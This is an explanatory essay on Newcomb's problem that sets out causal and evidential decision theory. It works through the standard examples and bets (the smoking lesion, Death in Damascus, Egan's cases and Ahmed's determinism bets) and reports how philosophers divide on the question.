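# Acausal Reasoning in Newcomb's Problem: Whether a Choice Can Be Evidence about What a Predictor Has Already Done

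## Newcomb's problem and the two ways of valuing a choice

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given her beliefs and desires. Someone who is good at forecasting people's choices has already forecast yours and, based on that forecast, has either put a large sum of money into a box or left it empty. Nothing you do now can change what is in the box, but your choice seems to give you a good deal of evidence about it. The puzzle is whether that evidence should affect your decision.

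The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* dates the puzzle to 1960 and credits it to the physicist William Newcomb. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it at a cocktail party through a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal. Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and in a 1969 essay, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". One principle, dominance, is to choose an act if it turns out better than the alternative however the world happens to be. The other is to maximize expected utility, which means choosing the act with the best average outcome, weighted by probability. Most people would accept both principles without much thought, but they lead to opposite choices in Newcomb's problem.

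### The boxes and the Predictor

You are in a room with two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and you keep whatever is inside. The Predictor, a being or process with a good record of forecasting such choices, has already forecast yours. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that you would one-box, and left the box empty if it forecast that you would two-box. You know all of this, but not which forecast the Predictor made.

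*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) sets out the order of events. The Predictor examines you, and perhaps your history, then makes the forecast and either fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. Nobody can alter the contents after that. You begin deliberating only then, and you can take as long as you want and change your mind freely. The order matters because if you deliberated before the forecast, your thoughts might help cause it, and the puzzle would lose its point.

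Further conditions rule out easy ways around the problem. The Predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. Neal points out that Nozick explicitly set aside influence backwards in time. You care only about the money, and twice as much money is worth twice as much to you. You will play only once, so you have no reason to build a reputation for later rounds.

Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, note that Nozick's original problem differs from the version most people now tell in that both boxes were opaque and he put no number on the Predictor's reliability. The opaque boxes don't matter, since Nozick's chooser knows about the $1,000 anyway. But any calculation needs a number for the reliability, and Schmidtz and Wright use 90%.

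These are the four possible outcomes:

| | The Predictor forecast one-boxing, so the opaque box holds $1,000,000 | The Predictor forecast two-boxing, so the opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| **You take only the opaque box** | $1,000,000 | Nothing |
| **You take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### The case for each choice

Two-boxers consider each column of the table separately. If the million is in the opaque box, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 and taking only the opaque box gets you $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both gets you $1,000 and taking only the opaque box gets you nothing. Two-boxers conclude that you should take both, because you come out $1,000 ahead in either case and your choice can't change whether the million is there.

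The argument for one-boxing takes each row of the table in turn and uses the Predictor's record to judge the likely outcome. If you take only the opaque box, the Predictor very probably foresaw this, and the box very probably holds $1,000,000. If you take both boxes, the Predictor very probably foresaw that too, and you will very probably leave with $1,000. A high chance of $1,000,000 is worth much more than a high chance of $1,000, so you should take only the opaque box. Past one-boxers have mostly left much richer than past two-boxers, though this may not settle which choice is right.

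The dominance principle is false without some restriction, even though it looks like the safer of the two because it needs no probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. She reasons that studying is wasted effort if she is going to pass and also if she is going to fail, so she had better not study. Her reasoning has exactly the same form as the two-boxer's, but it goes wrong because studying makes her more likely to pass. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, which works through the same example, she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't, and it would be absurd for her to ignore the difference.

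So dominance holds only where the states of the world (the columns) are independent of the acts (the rows). But independence can be probabilistic or causal. A state is probabilistically independent of your act if it is equally likely whichever act you do, and causally independent if your act has no influence on whether it obtains. Passing the exam depends on studying in both senses, so the student's argument fails on either reading. The contents of the opaque box are causally independent of your choice but probabilistically dependent on it. If dominance requires only causal independence, it applies to Newcomb's problem and you should two-box. If it requires probabilistic independence, it does not apply, and nothing competes with the expected-utility argument for one-boxing. On this account, each camp accuses the other of much the same mistake, setting up the table with the wrong kind of states.

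### Evidence and influence

An act is evidence for a state when the state is more probable given that you do the act than given that you don't. An act causally influences a state when doing it helps bring about or prevent the state. Studying helps you pass an exam, so it is also evidence that you will pass. Most everyday decisions are like this, which is presumably why few people needed the distinction before 1969.

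The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates evidence without influence with a coin whose bias you don't know. Suppose the coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and you consider the two equally likely. Before any toss, you should give heads on the second toss a probability of 50%. If the first toss lands heads, the probability that the coin favors heads rises to 90%, and the probability of heads on the second toss rises to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The first toss doesn't affect the second, but it gives you information about the coin's bias, which affects both results.

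One toss of a possibly biased coin can be evidence about the next without causing it, but nobody chooses how a coin lands. In Newcomb's problem, the evidence is a choice. Something about you when the Predictor examined you influences both the forecast and your choice, so your choice is evidence about the forecast even though it comes later. A Newcomb-like problem is any decision in which an act is evidence about something it does not cause. Acausal reasoning means counting a good state of affairs in favor of an act that goes with it but does not cause it. Someone who takes one box because one-boxers usually get a million dollars is reasoning this way.

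### Two formulas for expected utility

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that ranks acts by their expected utility conditional on your doing them. Write U(A & S) for how much you value doing act A in state S, and P(S | A) for the probability of S given that you do A. Then, adding up over all the states (that is what Σ means):

EDT value of A = Σ P(S | A) × U(A & S)

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a general theory of rational preference around this formula in 1965.

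Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that ranks acts by what they would bring about, holding fixed whatever they cannot affect. Philosophers have written it down in several ways, which agree about Newcomb's problem. David Lewis's version, from 1981, is the easiest to set beside EDT. Lewis divides up the possibilities by what he calls dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis, K, is a full statement of how the things you care about do and do not depend causally on your present acts. With Newcomb's boxes you have only two to consider: that the opaque box holds a million whatever you now do, and that it holds nothing whatever you now do. The formula is:

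CDT value of A = Σ P(K) × U(A & K)

Lewis's formula differs from EDT's in its probability term. It weights each hypothesis by your unconditional credence, or degree of belief, in it, and Lewis insisted on this in a remark that Neal quotes. Replacing P(K) with P(K | A) gives EDT's values. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who gave the causal theory its first full public statement in 1978, said that evidential expected utility measures how welcome the news would be that you are going to do the act, while causal expected utility measures how effective the act would be at getting you what you want.

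### Working the numbers

Let R, the Predictor's reliability, be the probability that the forecast is correct given the act you choose, and let R be 0.9. Given that you one-box, the probability that the opaque box holds a million is 0.9. Given that you two-box, it is 0.1. The EDT values are:

- One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

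An agent who follows EDT therefore takes one box, and the margin is enormous.

For CDT you need your credence that the million is already there, before you take your own choice into account. Call it p. The same p goes into both rows, because neither act has any effect on the contents:

- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000p
- Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000p + $1,000

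Under CDT, two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever the probability p that the box is full. R doesn't appear in the comparison either, so the Predictor's skill may well affect what you expect to find in the box, but it can't affect which act is better.

How good must the Predictor be before the two rules disagree? For a general R, the EDT value of one-boxing is $1,000,000R. The EDT value of two-boxing is $1,001,000(1 − R) + $1,000R, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − $1,000,000R. One-boxing comes out ahead when

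1,000,000R > 1,001,000 − 1,000,000R, that is, when R > 1,001,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.5005.

Taking only the opaque box has the higher evidential expected value even if the Predictor is only very slightly better than a coin flip. This surprises people who remember the Predictor as nearly infallible. The threshold is low because the visible prize is tiny next to the hidden one. With $100,000 in the transparent box, the required accuracy would be 0.55, and with $500,000 it would be 0.75. The low threshold also makes the problem less obviously pure science fiction, though whether anyone could really face it is disputed.

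The definition of R requires the Predictor to be right about one-boxers as often as about two-boxers, which a good overall record does not guarantee. If 95% of people two-box and the Predictor forecasts two-boxing for everybody, it is right 95% of the time. But the opaque box is then always empty, so your choice is no evidence about its contents, and even an agent who follows EDT should take both boxes. Isaac Levi, writing in 1975, took the Predictor's accuracy to mean the overall share of correct forecasts and concluded that the problem has no determinate answer. Neal replies that it is more natural to make accuracy conditional on the act, which measures the Predictor's skill whatever the mix of one-boxers and two-boxers. For EDT to recommend one-boxing, the probability of the million must be more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing.

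### Two companion cases

The boxes are artificial, and philosophers often test their views on two other Newcomb-like problems. One is the smoking lesion. Suppose, contrary to fact, that smoking does not cause cancer, and that the two are correlated because an inherited condition, such as a lesion, causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. In the version in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, smoking adds 1 to your utility and cancer subtracts 10. You put the chance of cancer at 80% if you smoke and 20% if you don't. Smoking corresponds to two-boxing because it leaves you slightly better off whether or not you get cancer, but is evidence that you will get it.

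The other is a prisoner's dilemma with a psychological twin. The police hold two partners in separate cells, and each must confess or stay silent. With the sentences used in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, both serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves eight. Each cares only about his own sentence, and each gets a shorter one by confessing, whatever the other does. The two also think alike and know it, so each is 80% confident that the other will choose as he does. One prisoner's silence would therefore be evidence that his partner is silent too, but it could not cause the partner's silence, because they can't communicate. Gibbard and Harper, and Lewis in 1979, observed that each prisoner then faces a Newcomb problem, with his partner's choice in place of the Predictor's forecast.

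### How philosophers divide

According to Slate, Nozick remarked in 1969 that people divide almost evenly between taking one box and taking both. Professional philosophers remain divided. The latest PhilPapers survey, from 2020, had 1,785 respondents, and 714 of them skipped the question on Newcomb's problem or said that they did not know it well enough. Of the other 1,071, 39% accepted or leaned toward two boxes, 31% toward one, and 31% gave some other answer, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. The figures add up to slightly over 100% because a few people endorsed more than one option.

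Specialists favor two-boxing by a much wider margin. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an online breakdown of the same data, reports that 73% of the 48 decision theorists in the sample favored two boxes and 21% favored one. The group is small, and the gap is hard to interpret. Perhaps studying the arguments for a long time leads people to two-box. It may also be that people who already find causal reasoning natural are more likely to go into decision theory, or that students pick up their teachers' views.

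A vote between one box and two also hides some of the disagreement, because people reach the same choice for different reasons. This report distinguishes five positions. Defenders of the causal view accept that your choice is evidence about the box, but deny that this gives you any reason to one-box, so they take both. On the evidential view, such evidence is reason enough to take one box, even when it concerns a past you cannot affect. A third group holds that the forecast depends on your choice, though not causally, because the Predictor in effect worked out what your way of deciding would produce. They conclude that you should choose as though you were settling the output of your own decision algorithm, as *Newcomb's Problem* on the Alignment Forum puts it. Defenders of the simulation view argue that a nearly perfect Predictor would have to run a conscious copy of you. You may then be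 that copy, and your one-boxing may cause the Predictor to put the million in the box. Defenders of the policy view say you should evaluate whole plans from a standpoint before the Predictor's examination, pick the plan that does best from there, and carry it out when you meet the boxes.

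## The causal view: the choice is evidence but gives no reason to take one box

Two-boxers who hold the causal view reject the step from "one-boxing is a sign that the million is there" to "so I have a reason to one-box". In the 1970s and early 1980s, several philosophers developed definitions of expected utility under which this step fails.

### Three ways to block the step

The earliest proposal is in a letter of May 1972. Robert Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, had just come across Nozick's puzzle and suggested changing the probability in the formula. For an act A with possible outcomes S₁ to Sₙ, he defined expected utility as:

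U(A) = P(A > S₁) × U(S₁) + … + P(A > Sₙ) × U(Sₙ)

Here A > S means "if I did A, S would obtain". EDT uses P(S | A) instead of P(A > S). Stalnaker proposed the change because he took deliberating to mean comparing what will happen if you do something with what would happen if you did something else. P(S | A) can be high just because A is a sign of S.

The two probabilities correspond to two ways of supposing something. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, illustrates them with the supposition that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. If you ask what would have happened, you will probably conclude that Hitler would have used them. If you instead add the supposition to everything you already know, including that he used none, you will conclude that something stopped him, perhaps sabotage. In Newcomb's problem, if you add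 the supposition that you take one box to what you already know, you infer that the Predictor foresaw it and filled the box. If you ask instead what would happen if you took one box, you keep the past as it is and change only the act.

Suppose you think you are equally likely to take one box or both. If the Predictor is right 90% of the time, your credence that the million is there is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. EDT uses the probability of the million given each act, which is 0.9 for one-boxing and 0.1 for two-boxing. Stalnaker's formula uses 0.5 for both, because your choice does not affect whether the million is there. By that formula, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000.

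Stalnaker wrote that only an ostrich would count such evidence as a reason to act, since you would be changing the evidence while knowing that you leave the facts unchanged. He applied the same reasoning to bets. If you take both boxes, you should then bet that you won't get the million, and if you take one, you should bet that you will. But this gives you no reason to wish you had chosen differently, because you would only have changed the fair odds. His formula also applies to evidence that is partly causal. He imagined a man who thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that a genetic disposition causes both. Smoking is evidence of cancer on either hypothesis, but it causes cancer only on the first, so only the half of his credence that he gives to the first counts against smoking.

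Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, which first appeared in 1978, also start from the question of what would happen if one did each act. Their measure of news value, V, uses conditional probabilities, and their measure of effectiveness, U, uses the probabilities of conditionals. On the Newcomb table with R at 0.9, the V of one-boxing is $799,000 higher than that of two-boxing. The million is 80 percentage points more likely given one-boxing, which adds $800,000, and leaving the other box behind subtracts $1,000. The $800,000 reflects what the Predictor did earlier, which your act does not affect. U therefore leaves it out, and the U of one-boxing is $1,000 lower than that of two-boxing.

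Conditionals cause problems when chance is involved. If you never toss a coin, there may be no fact about whether it would have landed heads, and then the probabilities of "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" may not add up to one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Skyrms, in 1980, and Lewis avoided this problem by building causal facts into the states, as Lewis's dependency hypotheses do. Gallow writes in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* (2024) that Lewis still thought there was a fact about the chances each act would give you.

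Lewis's insistence on unconditional credences blocks the step from evidence to reason, but only if you also choose the right states. Suppose you redraw the table like this:

| | The Predictor is right | The Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Take only the opaque box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Your unconditional credence that the Predictor is right is 0.9. If you use it in both rows, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, the same values EDT gives. Lewis's theory excludes this table because whether the Predictor is right depends causally on what you do. If the box is full, taking one box would make the forecast right and taking both would make it wrong. A dependency hypothesis has to be something your act does not affect, such as the contents of the box. For Lewis, counting anything more in favor of one-boxing is "an irrational policy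 of managing the news".

None of this gives a committed one-boxer much reason to change her mind. Stalnaker was candid that he started from the conviction that two-boxing was the only rational choice. He saw that the usual formula implied otherwise, and found one that supported two-boxing. That is a good way to build a theory, but the conviction needs independent support.

### The friend who can see into the box

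One argument for taking both boxes goes back to Nozick's 1969 essay. In Neal's version, a friend is standing on the other side of the boxes, and the opaque one has an open back. She can see what is in it but isn't allowed to speak to you. If it is empty, she hopes you will take both boxes so that you at least get $1,000. If it holds the million, she also hopes you will take both, since you will then get $1,001,000. You know what she would advise without hearing it, so you may as well follow the advice, whether or not she exists.

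The best act given all the facts can differ from the best act given what you know, and we usually expect you to go by the second because you don't have all the facts. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* compares a case in which miners are trapped in one of two shafts and you can block one shaft against a flood. The best act given all the facts is to block the shaft the miners are in, but you don't know which one that is, and it is arguably wiser to block neither. In Newcomb's problem you do know which act is best given all the facts, because taking both boxes is better whether or not the predictor has put the million in the opaque box. So a one-boxer chooses an act that she knows a fully informed adviser would reject.

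I suspect this is the most persuasive case for two-boxing, but a one-boxer can resist it. The friend has already seen the contents, so only you get evidence about them from your choice. If such evidence is a reason, you have a reason that she lacks, and her advice doesn't take it into account. So the argument also needs the principle that you should do now what you know you would want to do if you knew more.

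### A Predictor who is certain to be right

Nozick thought that people would hesitate only if the Predictor was almost certain to be right. Neal quotes him as presuming that everyone would take both boxes if the probability of a correct forecast were only 0.6. Neal doubts this, and it is hard to see how either theory could justify such a high cutoff. Under EDT, taking one box is better whenever the probability is above 0.5005, while under CDT, taking both is better at any probability.

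Some philosophers who are otherwise tempted by two-boxing say that you should obviously take one box if the Predictor is certain to be right, because your options are then a million dollars or a thousand. Howard Sobel argued in 1994 that this description of the options oversimplifies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees. Someone who one-boxes in front of an infallible Predictor is sure to get a million, but she would have had another $1,000 if she had taken both boxes. Certainty turns the 0.9 and 0.1 in EDT's calculation into 1 and 0, but it doesn't give your act any influence over what is in the box, so your credence that the box is full still applies equally to both acts.

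This is consistent, but it requires Sobel to distinguish between being certain that the forecast *is* right and being certain that it *would have been* right whatever you did. If you took one box and had the second certainty, you would have to say that the box would have been empty had you taken both. A two-boxer can grant only the first, and so must say that a successful one-boxer would have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, an outcome that everyone was certain would not occur. Many people find this the hardest part of the causal view to believe. Neal doesn't consider a perfect Predictor, because he can't see how one is possible in the real world, or how anyone could be absolutely certain of facing one.

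Causalists have to accept that two-boxers usually end up poorer than one-boxers, but they deny that this makes two-boxing irrational. They can agree that it is worth becoming a one-boxer before the Predictor examines you, since that could affect the prediction.

### Paying to learn the cause

John Pollock described a case in which you can buy the knowledge the friend has. In *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem* (2010), he defended a form of causal decision theory by considering how the Predictor makes the forecast. In the case, as Neal reports it, the Predictor relies on a gene. It fills the opaque box for people with the variant whose carriers tend to take one box, and leaves it empty for people with the variant whose carriers tend to take both. A genetic test would tell you which variant you have, and so what is in the box. Pollock considered a free test and one that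 costs $500. He claimed that once you know your variant, it is uncontroversial that you should take both boxes. Since you would take both whatever the result, you should take both without paying for the test.

Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, replied that you face different problems before and after the test. Your choice is a sign of what is in the box only before the test, because afterwards you already know. So it is consistent for one act to be rational before the test and another after it. You could object that the test changes only what your choice indicates, not your beliefs about what it causes. Ahmed said that treating such a change as irrelevant assumes that EDT is false.

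Neal's answer is to look for a case in which the change does seem irrelevant. He adapts the smoking lesion so that everyone wants to smoke and has the same beliefs about it, and the lesion works by inclining people toward a decision rule, such as CDT, that leads them to smoke. You can pay a small sum to learn whether you have it. A follower of CDT wouldn't pay, because she is going to smoke whatever the result. A follower of EDT, Neal thinks, would pay for the test and then smoke whatever the result, and this strikes him as clearly irrational. He thinks the same about paying Pollock's $500, as long as the test is a rare piece of luck that comes up after the forecast. (If many people could take the test, it would spoil the data that the Predictor relies on.)

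Whether EDT recommends paying for the test depends on how good a sign paying is that the box is full. Let q be the probability that the box is full given that a follower of EDT buys the test. Buying it and then taking both boxes has an evidential value of $1,000,000q + $500, since she gains the visible $1,000 and loses the $500 fee. Taking one box untested is worth $900,000, so she should pay only if q is above 0.8995. It might be, because followers of CDT never pay, and so paying might be as good a sign of the one-boxing gene as one-boxing is. In that case q is 0.9, and she spends $500 on the test even though she will take both boxes whatever the result, because EDT recommends taking both only once she has seen it. Neal is right that this looks silly. But if q is below 0.8995, she keeps her $500, as a two-boxer would, and the story is no objection to EDT.

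EDT does worse when the payment is to avoid information. In an exercise in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a demon who is right about 95% of the time threatens to show you what is in the box unless you pay £100,000. If you look, you will take both boxes, which is a sign that the box is empty, so EDT values this option at £51,000. If you pay and then take one box without looking, EDT puts the value at £850,000, so it recommends paying. Skyrms pointed out this consequence in 1982. A causalist pays nothing to learn the contents or to avoid learning them, because she takes both boxes either way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Nielsen showed in 2024 that only CDT respects the value of information.

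Neal also tries to explain why Pollock's story hasn't persuaded one-boxers. He thinks they rightly suspect that no single gene could link the choice to the prediction. So he describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in their churches, the books they have read, what they eat and no doubt much else. A Predictor there is right 80% of the time, and might be using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. You have only a vague idea how any of this connects your choice with the prediction. Neal argues that if you learned every connection, you would see that you should take both boxes. He concludes that since this holds for any set of connections you might discover, you should take both now. The town makes the Predictor much easier to believe in, but a more realistic story can't establish Neal's last step, which Ahmed rejects.

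### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, a causalist can ignore what the Predictor probably did, because she would take both boxes either way. In other problems, her choice depends on what the Predictor probably did, so she has to consider what she can infer about that from her own leanings.

The standard example is a passage by Gibbard and Harper (1978), reposted online as *Death in Damascus*. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo and finds Death there. Death works from an appointment book that lists a time and a city for each person, compiled weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions. You die if you are in the listed city and survive otherwise. The man knows all this. He can't change the entry, but whichever city he goes to, his choice is strong evidence that the book lists it.

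Suppose the book is right 90% of the time, and he values survival at 1 and death at 0. Let d be his credence that his appointment is in Damascus. The causal expected utility of staying in Damascus is then 1 − d, and that of going to Aleppo is d.

He might begin with d at 0.4. Damascus is then worth 0.6 and Aleppo 0.4, so he decides to stay. But his decision is new evidence. If he is sure he will stay, d should be 0.9, which makes Damascus worth only 0.1 and Aleppo 0.9, so he decides to leave. Once he is sure of that, d falls to 0.1, and Damascus is worth 0.9 again. CDT's advice is sensible at every moment, given what he believes, but taking it changes what he should believe and so reverses the advice. EDT avoids this problem because it gives him a 10% chance of survival in either city and so ranks them equally.

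The causalist has not quite conceded that such evidence is a reason. She uses her leaning to update d, but then applies the same d to both cities, whereas EDT evaluates staying with one probability and leaving with another. The same updating is harmless in Newcomb's problem. As you become surer that you will take both boxes, your credence that the opaque one is full should drop from 0.5 toward 0.1, but two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead throughout.

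The usual repair is to make the man's deliberation more gradual. Skyrms (1982, 1990) modeled an agent who repeatedly adjusts how likely she is to do each act in light of its current expected utility, until she has no reason to change further. Let x be the man's probability of staying in Damascus. Then d = 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x. If x is above 0.5, so is d, and Aleppo looks better, while Damascus looks better if x is below 0.5. Either way, his adjustments move x back toward 0.5, where each city gives him an even chance and he stops adjusting.

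How he adjusts can affect where he ends up, as a gentler example from *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* shows. You can have one of three boxes, and a very good predictor has filled them as follows:

| | Forecast: red | Forecast: green | Forecast: transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Take red** | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| **Take green** | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| **Take transparent** | £100 | £100 | £100 |

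If you think the three forecasts are equally likely, red is best, at about £103. If you then jump to being sure of red, green looks better, at £130. If you jump to green, the transparent box looks better, and once you are sure of that, you stop, because all three boxes are worth £100. But if you shift your inclinations a little at a time, you settle at two-thirds red and one-third green, where each of those boxes is worth £110 and the transparent one still only £100. So the advice to deliberate until you reach equilibrium is incomplete, because where you end up depends on how you adjust your inclinations.

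Once the man has reached equilibrium, he can let a coin decide where he goes, if he has one and Death can't predict how it will land. He will then have no reason to wish he had chosen outright. Without a coin, he still has to go somewhere, and once he is on the road to Aleppo, he has good evidence that Death will be waiting there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Frank Arntzenius, in 2008, and James Joyce, in 2012, both held that rational deliberation can end in a probability for each option instead of a decision for one of them. They also agreed that the agent may then regret whatever he does. Arntzenius thought this regret counts against the rationality of the act, but Joyce disagreed.

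### Egan's counterexamples

Andy Egan argued in 2007 that CDT gives the wrong answer in some cases of this kind where the right answer is clear. In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood assigns numbers to one of them. You can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like to be rid of them, unless you are one yourself, and you are virtually certain that only a psychopath would press it. Pressing is worth +10 if you aren't a psychopath and −90 if you are, and not pressing is worth 0. If p is your credence that you are a psychopath, CDT values pressing at 10(1 − p) − 90p, which is 10 − 100p. This is positive when p is below 0.1, as it would be for most of us, so CDT recommends pressing even though you are nearly sure that anyone who presses will die. In another of Egan's cases, an assassin knows that pulling the trigger is evidence of a brain lesion that ruins his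 aim.

Wedgwood rejects EDT. He thinks that two-boxing is rational and that "leaving money on the table is just foolish," so one can't dismiss the objection as a defense of one-boxing.

Causalists can answer that p was out of date. If pressing is a sure sign of psychopathy and not pressing a sure sign of its absence, p should equal your probability of pressing. If p starts at 0.05, pressing is worth 5. As you become more inclined to press, p rises and the value of pressing falls, until p reaches 0.1 and pressing is worth nothing. Arntzenius and Joyce hold that you shouldn't act on CDT's advice until you have taken this freely available information into account. Once you have, CDT no longer recommends pressing. But you are left indifferent, with a 10% inclination to press even though pressing will almost certainly kill you, while Egan and Wedgwood think it obvious that you should refuse. Wedgwood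 and Ahmed have also objected that deliberation ought to settle on an option.

Another reply uses Richard Jeffrey's idea that a decision should be ratifiable, meaning that the act still looks best once you suppose you have decided on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favors this reply and holds that Egan's cases count only against evaluating every option on the same information. But as Wedgwood points out, neither option here is ratifiable. If you have decided to press, not pressing looks better, at 0 against −90, and if you have decided not to press, pressing looks better, at 10 against 0.

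J. Dmitri Gallow, in 2020, and David Barnett, in 2022, therefore proposed comparing how far each option falls short of the alternative. An option's score is its value minus the alternative's value, both calculated on the supposition that you choose that option. Pressing scores −90 and not pressing scores −10, so you shouldn't press, which is Egan's verdict. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing scores $1,000 and one-boxing scores −$1,000, so you should still take both boxes. This seems to me the best of the repairs, but Jack Spencer argued in 2023 that it sometimes forbids an option that the agent will take and that has better prospects than any other, given what taking it reveals. In 2024, he and Rhys Borchert argued that solutions to unstable problems are in general hard to reconcile with two-boxing.

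## The evidential view: evidence about the past is reason enough

An evidentialist needs none of these repairs, because she counts what an act indicates as a reason for or against doing it. She asks what to expect if she does each act and picks the act with the best prospects, even if part of what it indicates is already settled. Her case rests partly on the simplicity of this rule and partly on a set of bets, most of them devised by Arif Ahmed, in which a follower of CDT seems to choose a guaranteed loss.

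### Judging an act by what to expect

In Leonard Savage's 1954 decision theory, each state of the world has the same probability whatever you do. That works for a bet on a coin toss, but not for a student whose chance of passing an exam depends on whether she studies. *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price, 2011) describes Jeffrey's theory as an attempt to cover such cases. Because Jeffrey's formula uses probabilities given the act, it accounts for the student's influence over the result without mentioning causation. Evidentialists see no reason to add a separate notion of cause.

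A one-boxer who reasons this way doesn't claim to change the past. Lewis, a two-boxer, explained the disagreement with two conditionals. One-boxers rely on "if I take one box, I will be a millionaire", and two-boxers on "if I took only one box, I would be poorer by a thousand". Both can be true. An evidentialist can agree that the box's contents are already fixed and that she is leaving $1,000 behind. She denies only that the second conditional should decide her choice.

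Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, accepted that familiar decisions can't settle the dispute, because the two theories normally agree about them. He gave four other reasons for rejecting the causal approach. One is that CDT is more complex, since it needs beliefs about causal dependence as well as the credences and values that EDT uses. Another is that CDT implies that in some situations every possible act is irrational, and the man who meets Death in Damascus seems to be in one. These are real drawbacks, but a two-boxer will gladly accept them if EDT gives the wrong answer about the boxes.

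Horwich also complained that CDT has an arbitrary time bias, and that it separates what you ought to do from what you ought to hope for. A two-boxer should hope to discover that she is about to take one box, since that would be a sign of the million, yet she thinks she ought to take both. She is unlikely to see either feature as a fault. She disregards evidence about the past because she can't affect the past, and she would take that evidence into account if causes could run backward. Gibbard and Harper distinguished news value from effectiveness to allow for the gap between hope and action. So these two complaints mostly restate the disagreement, and the evidentialist needs cases that a causalist will find awkward by her own standards.

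### Betting on the past

Ahmed published such a case in 2013. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives a version in which you must either raise your arm or keep it down, and either way you are betting on a proposition P. P is the proposition that the state of the universe at noon yesterday, together with the actual laws of nature, guarantees that you will keep your arm down. The stakes are:

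| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Raise your arm** | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| **Keep it down** | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

You are certain that determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature settle everything that happens, including what you do now. (Ahmed asks only that you be highly confident of this.) You are also certain that you have no influence over the past or the laws.

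P is about yesterday and the laws, so a causalist gives it the same probability, p, whichever act she is considering:

- Raising your arm: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
- Keeping it down: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Raising your arm comes out $9 better whatever p is. But if determinism is true, P is true exactly when you keep your arm down, so you lose $1 if you raise it and win $1 if you keep it down. Raising your arm looks better because the calculation includes winning $10 and losing $10, neither of which can happen. EDT gives those outcomes no weight. It values raising your arm at −$1 and keeping it down at $1, so it recommends keeping it down.

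Causalists usually handle unstable cases by having the agent update on her own leanings, but that doesn't help here. As she becomes surer that she will raise her arm, p falls toward zero, and raising it is still $9 ahead. After losing her dollar, she can say that she would have lost ten by keeping her arm down. A two-boxer with an empty box can make a similar comparison. But an ordinary Predictor sometimes makes mistakes, so people do occasionally leave with nothing or with $1,001,000, whereas the ten-dollar loss in Ahmed's bet would have required a different past or different laws. Kment likens raising your arm to betting that you are not making that very bet.

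James Joyce defended CDT's advice in a 2016 review of Ahmed's book. He considered someone who is highly confident, but not certain, that determinism is true. Joyce argued that if it is true, only one act is open to her and she isn't really facing a choice, so she should evaluate her options on the assumption that it is false. On that assumption, raising her arm is clearly better. Kment answers with another bet. One option pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. The other loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, someone nearly certain of determinism should take the second option, accepting an almost certain loss of $1,000,000 for a slim chance of winning $1. It is hard to see how Joyce could avoid this conclusion without giving up his defense.

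Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson proposed a smaller change, ignoring any outcome that you are certain would break the laws. This removes the impossible $10 win and $10 loss, so keeping your arm down comes out best. But Kment restores the problem by adding a coin that was tossed yesterday and had a 40% chance of landing heads. Raising your arm now pays $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads, and keeping it down pays $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. You can win or lose with either act without breaking any law, so the proposal no longer excludes any outcomes. The causal values are 0.4 + 0.6p for raising your arm and 0.6p for keeping it down. Yet someone certain of determinism should expect to win 40% of the time by raising their arm and 60% of the time by keeping it down.

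### Betting on the laws of nature

In a companion case, also from 2013, you are confident that a principle L is true, and certain that if true, it is a deterministic law of nature. You can assert or deny L, and you care only about saying something true. Ahmed thinks you should assert it.

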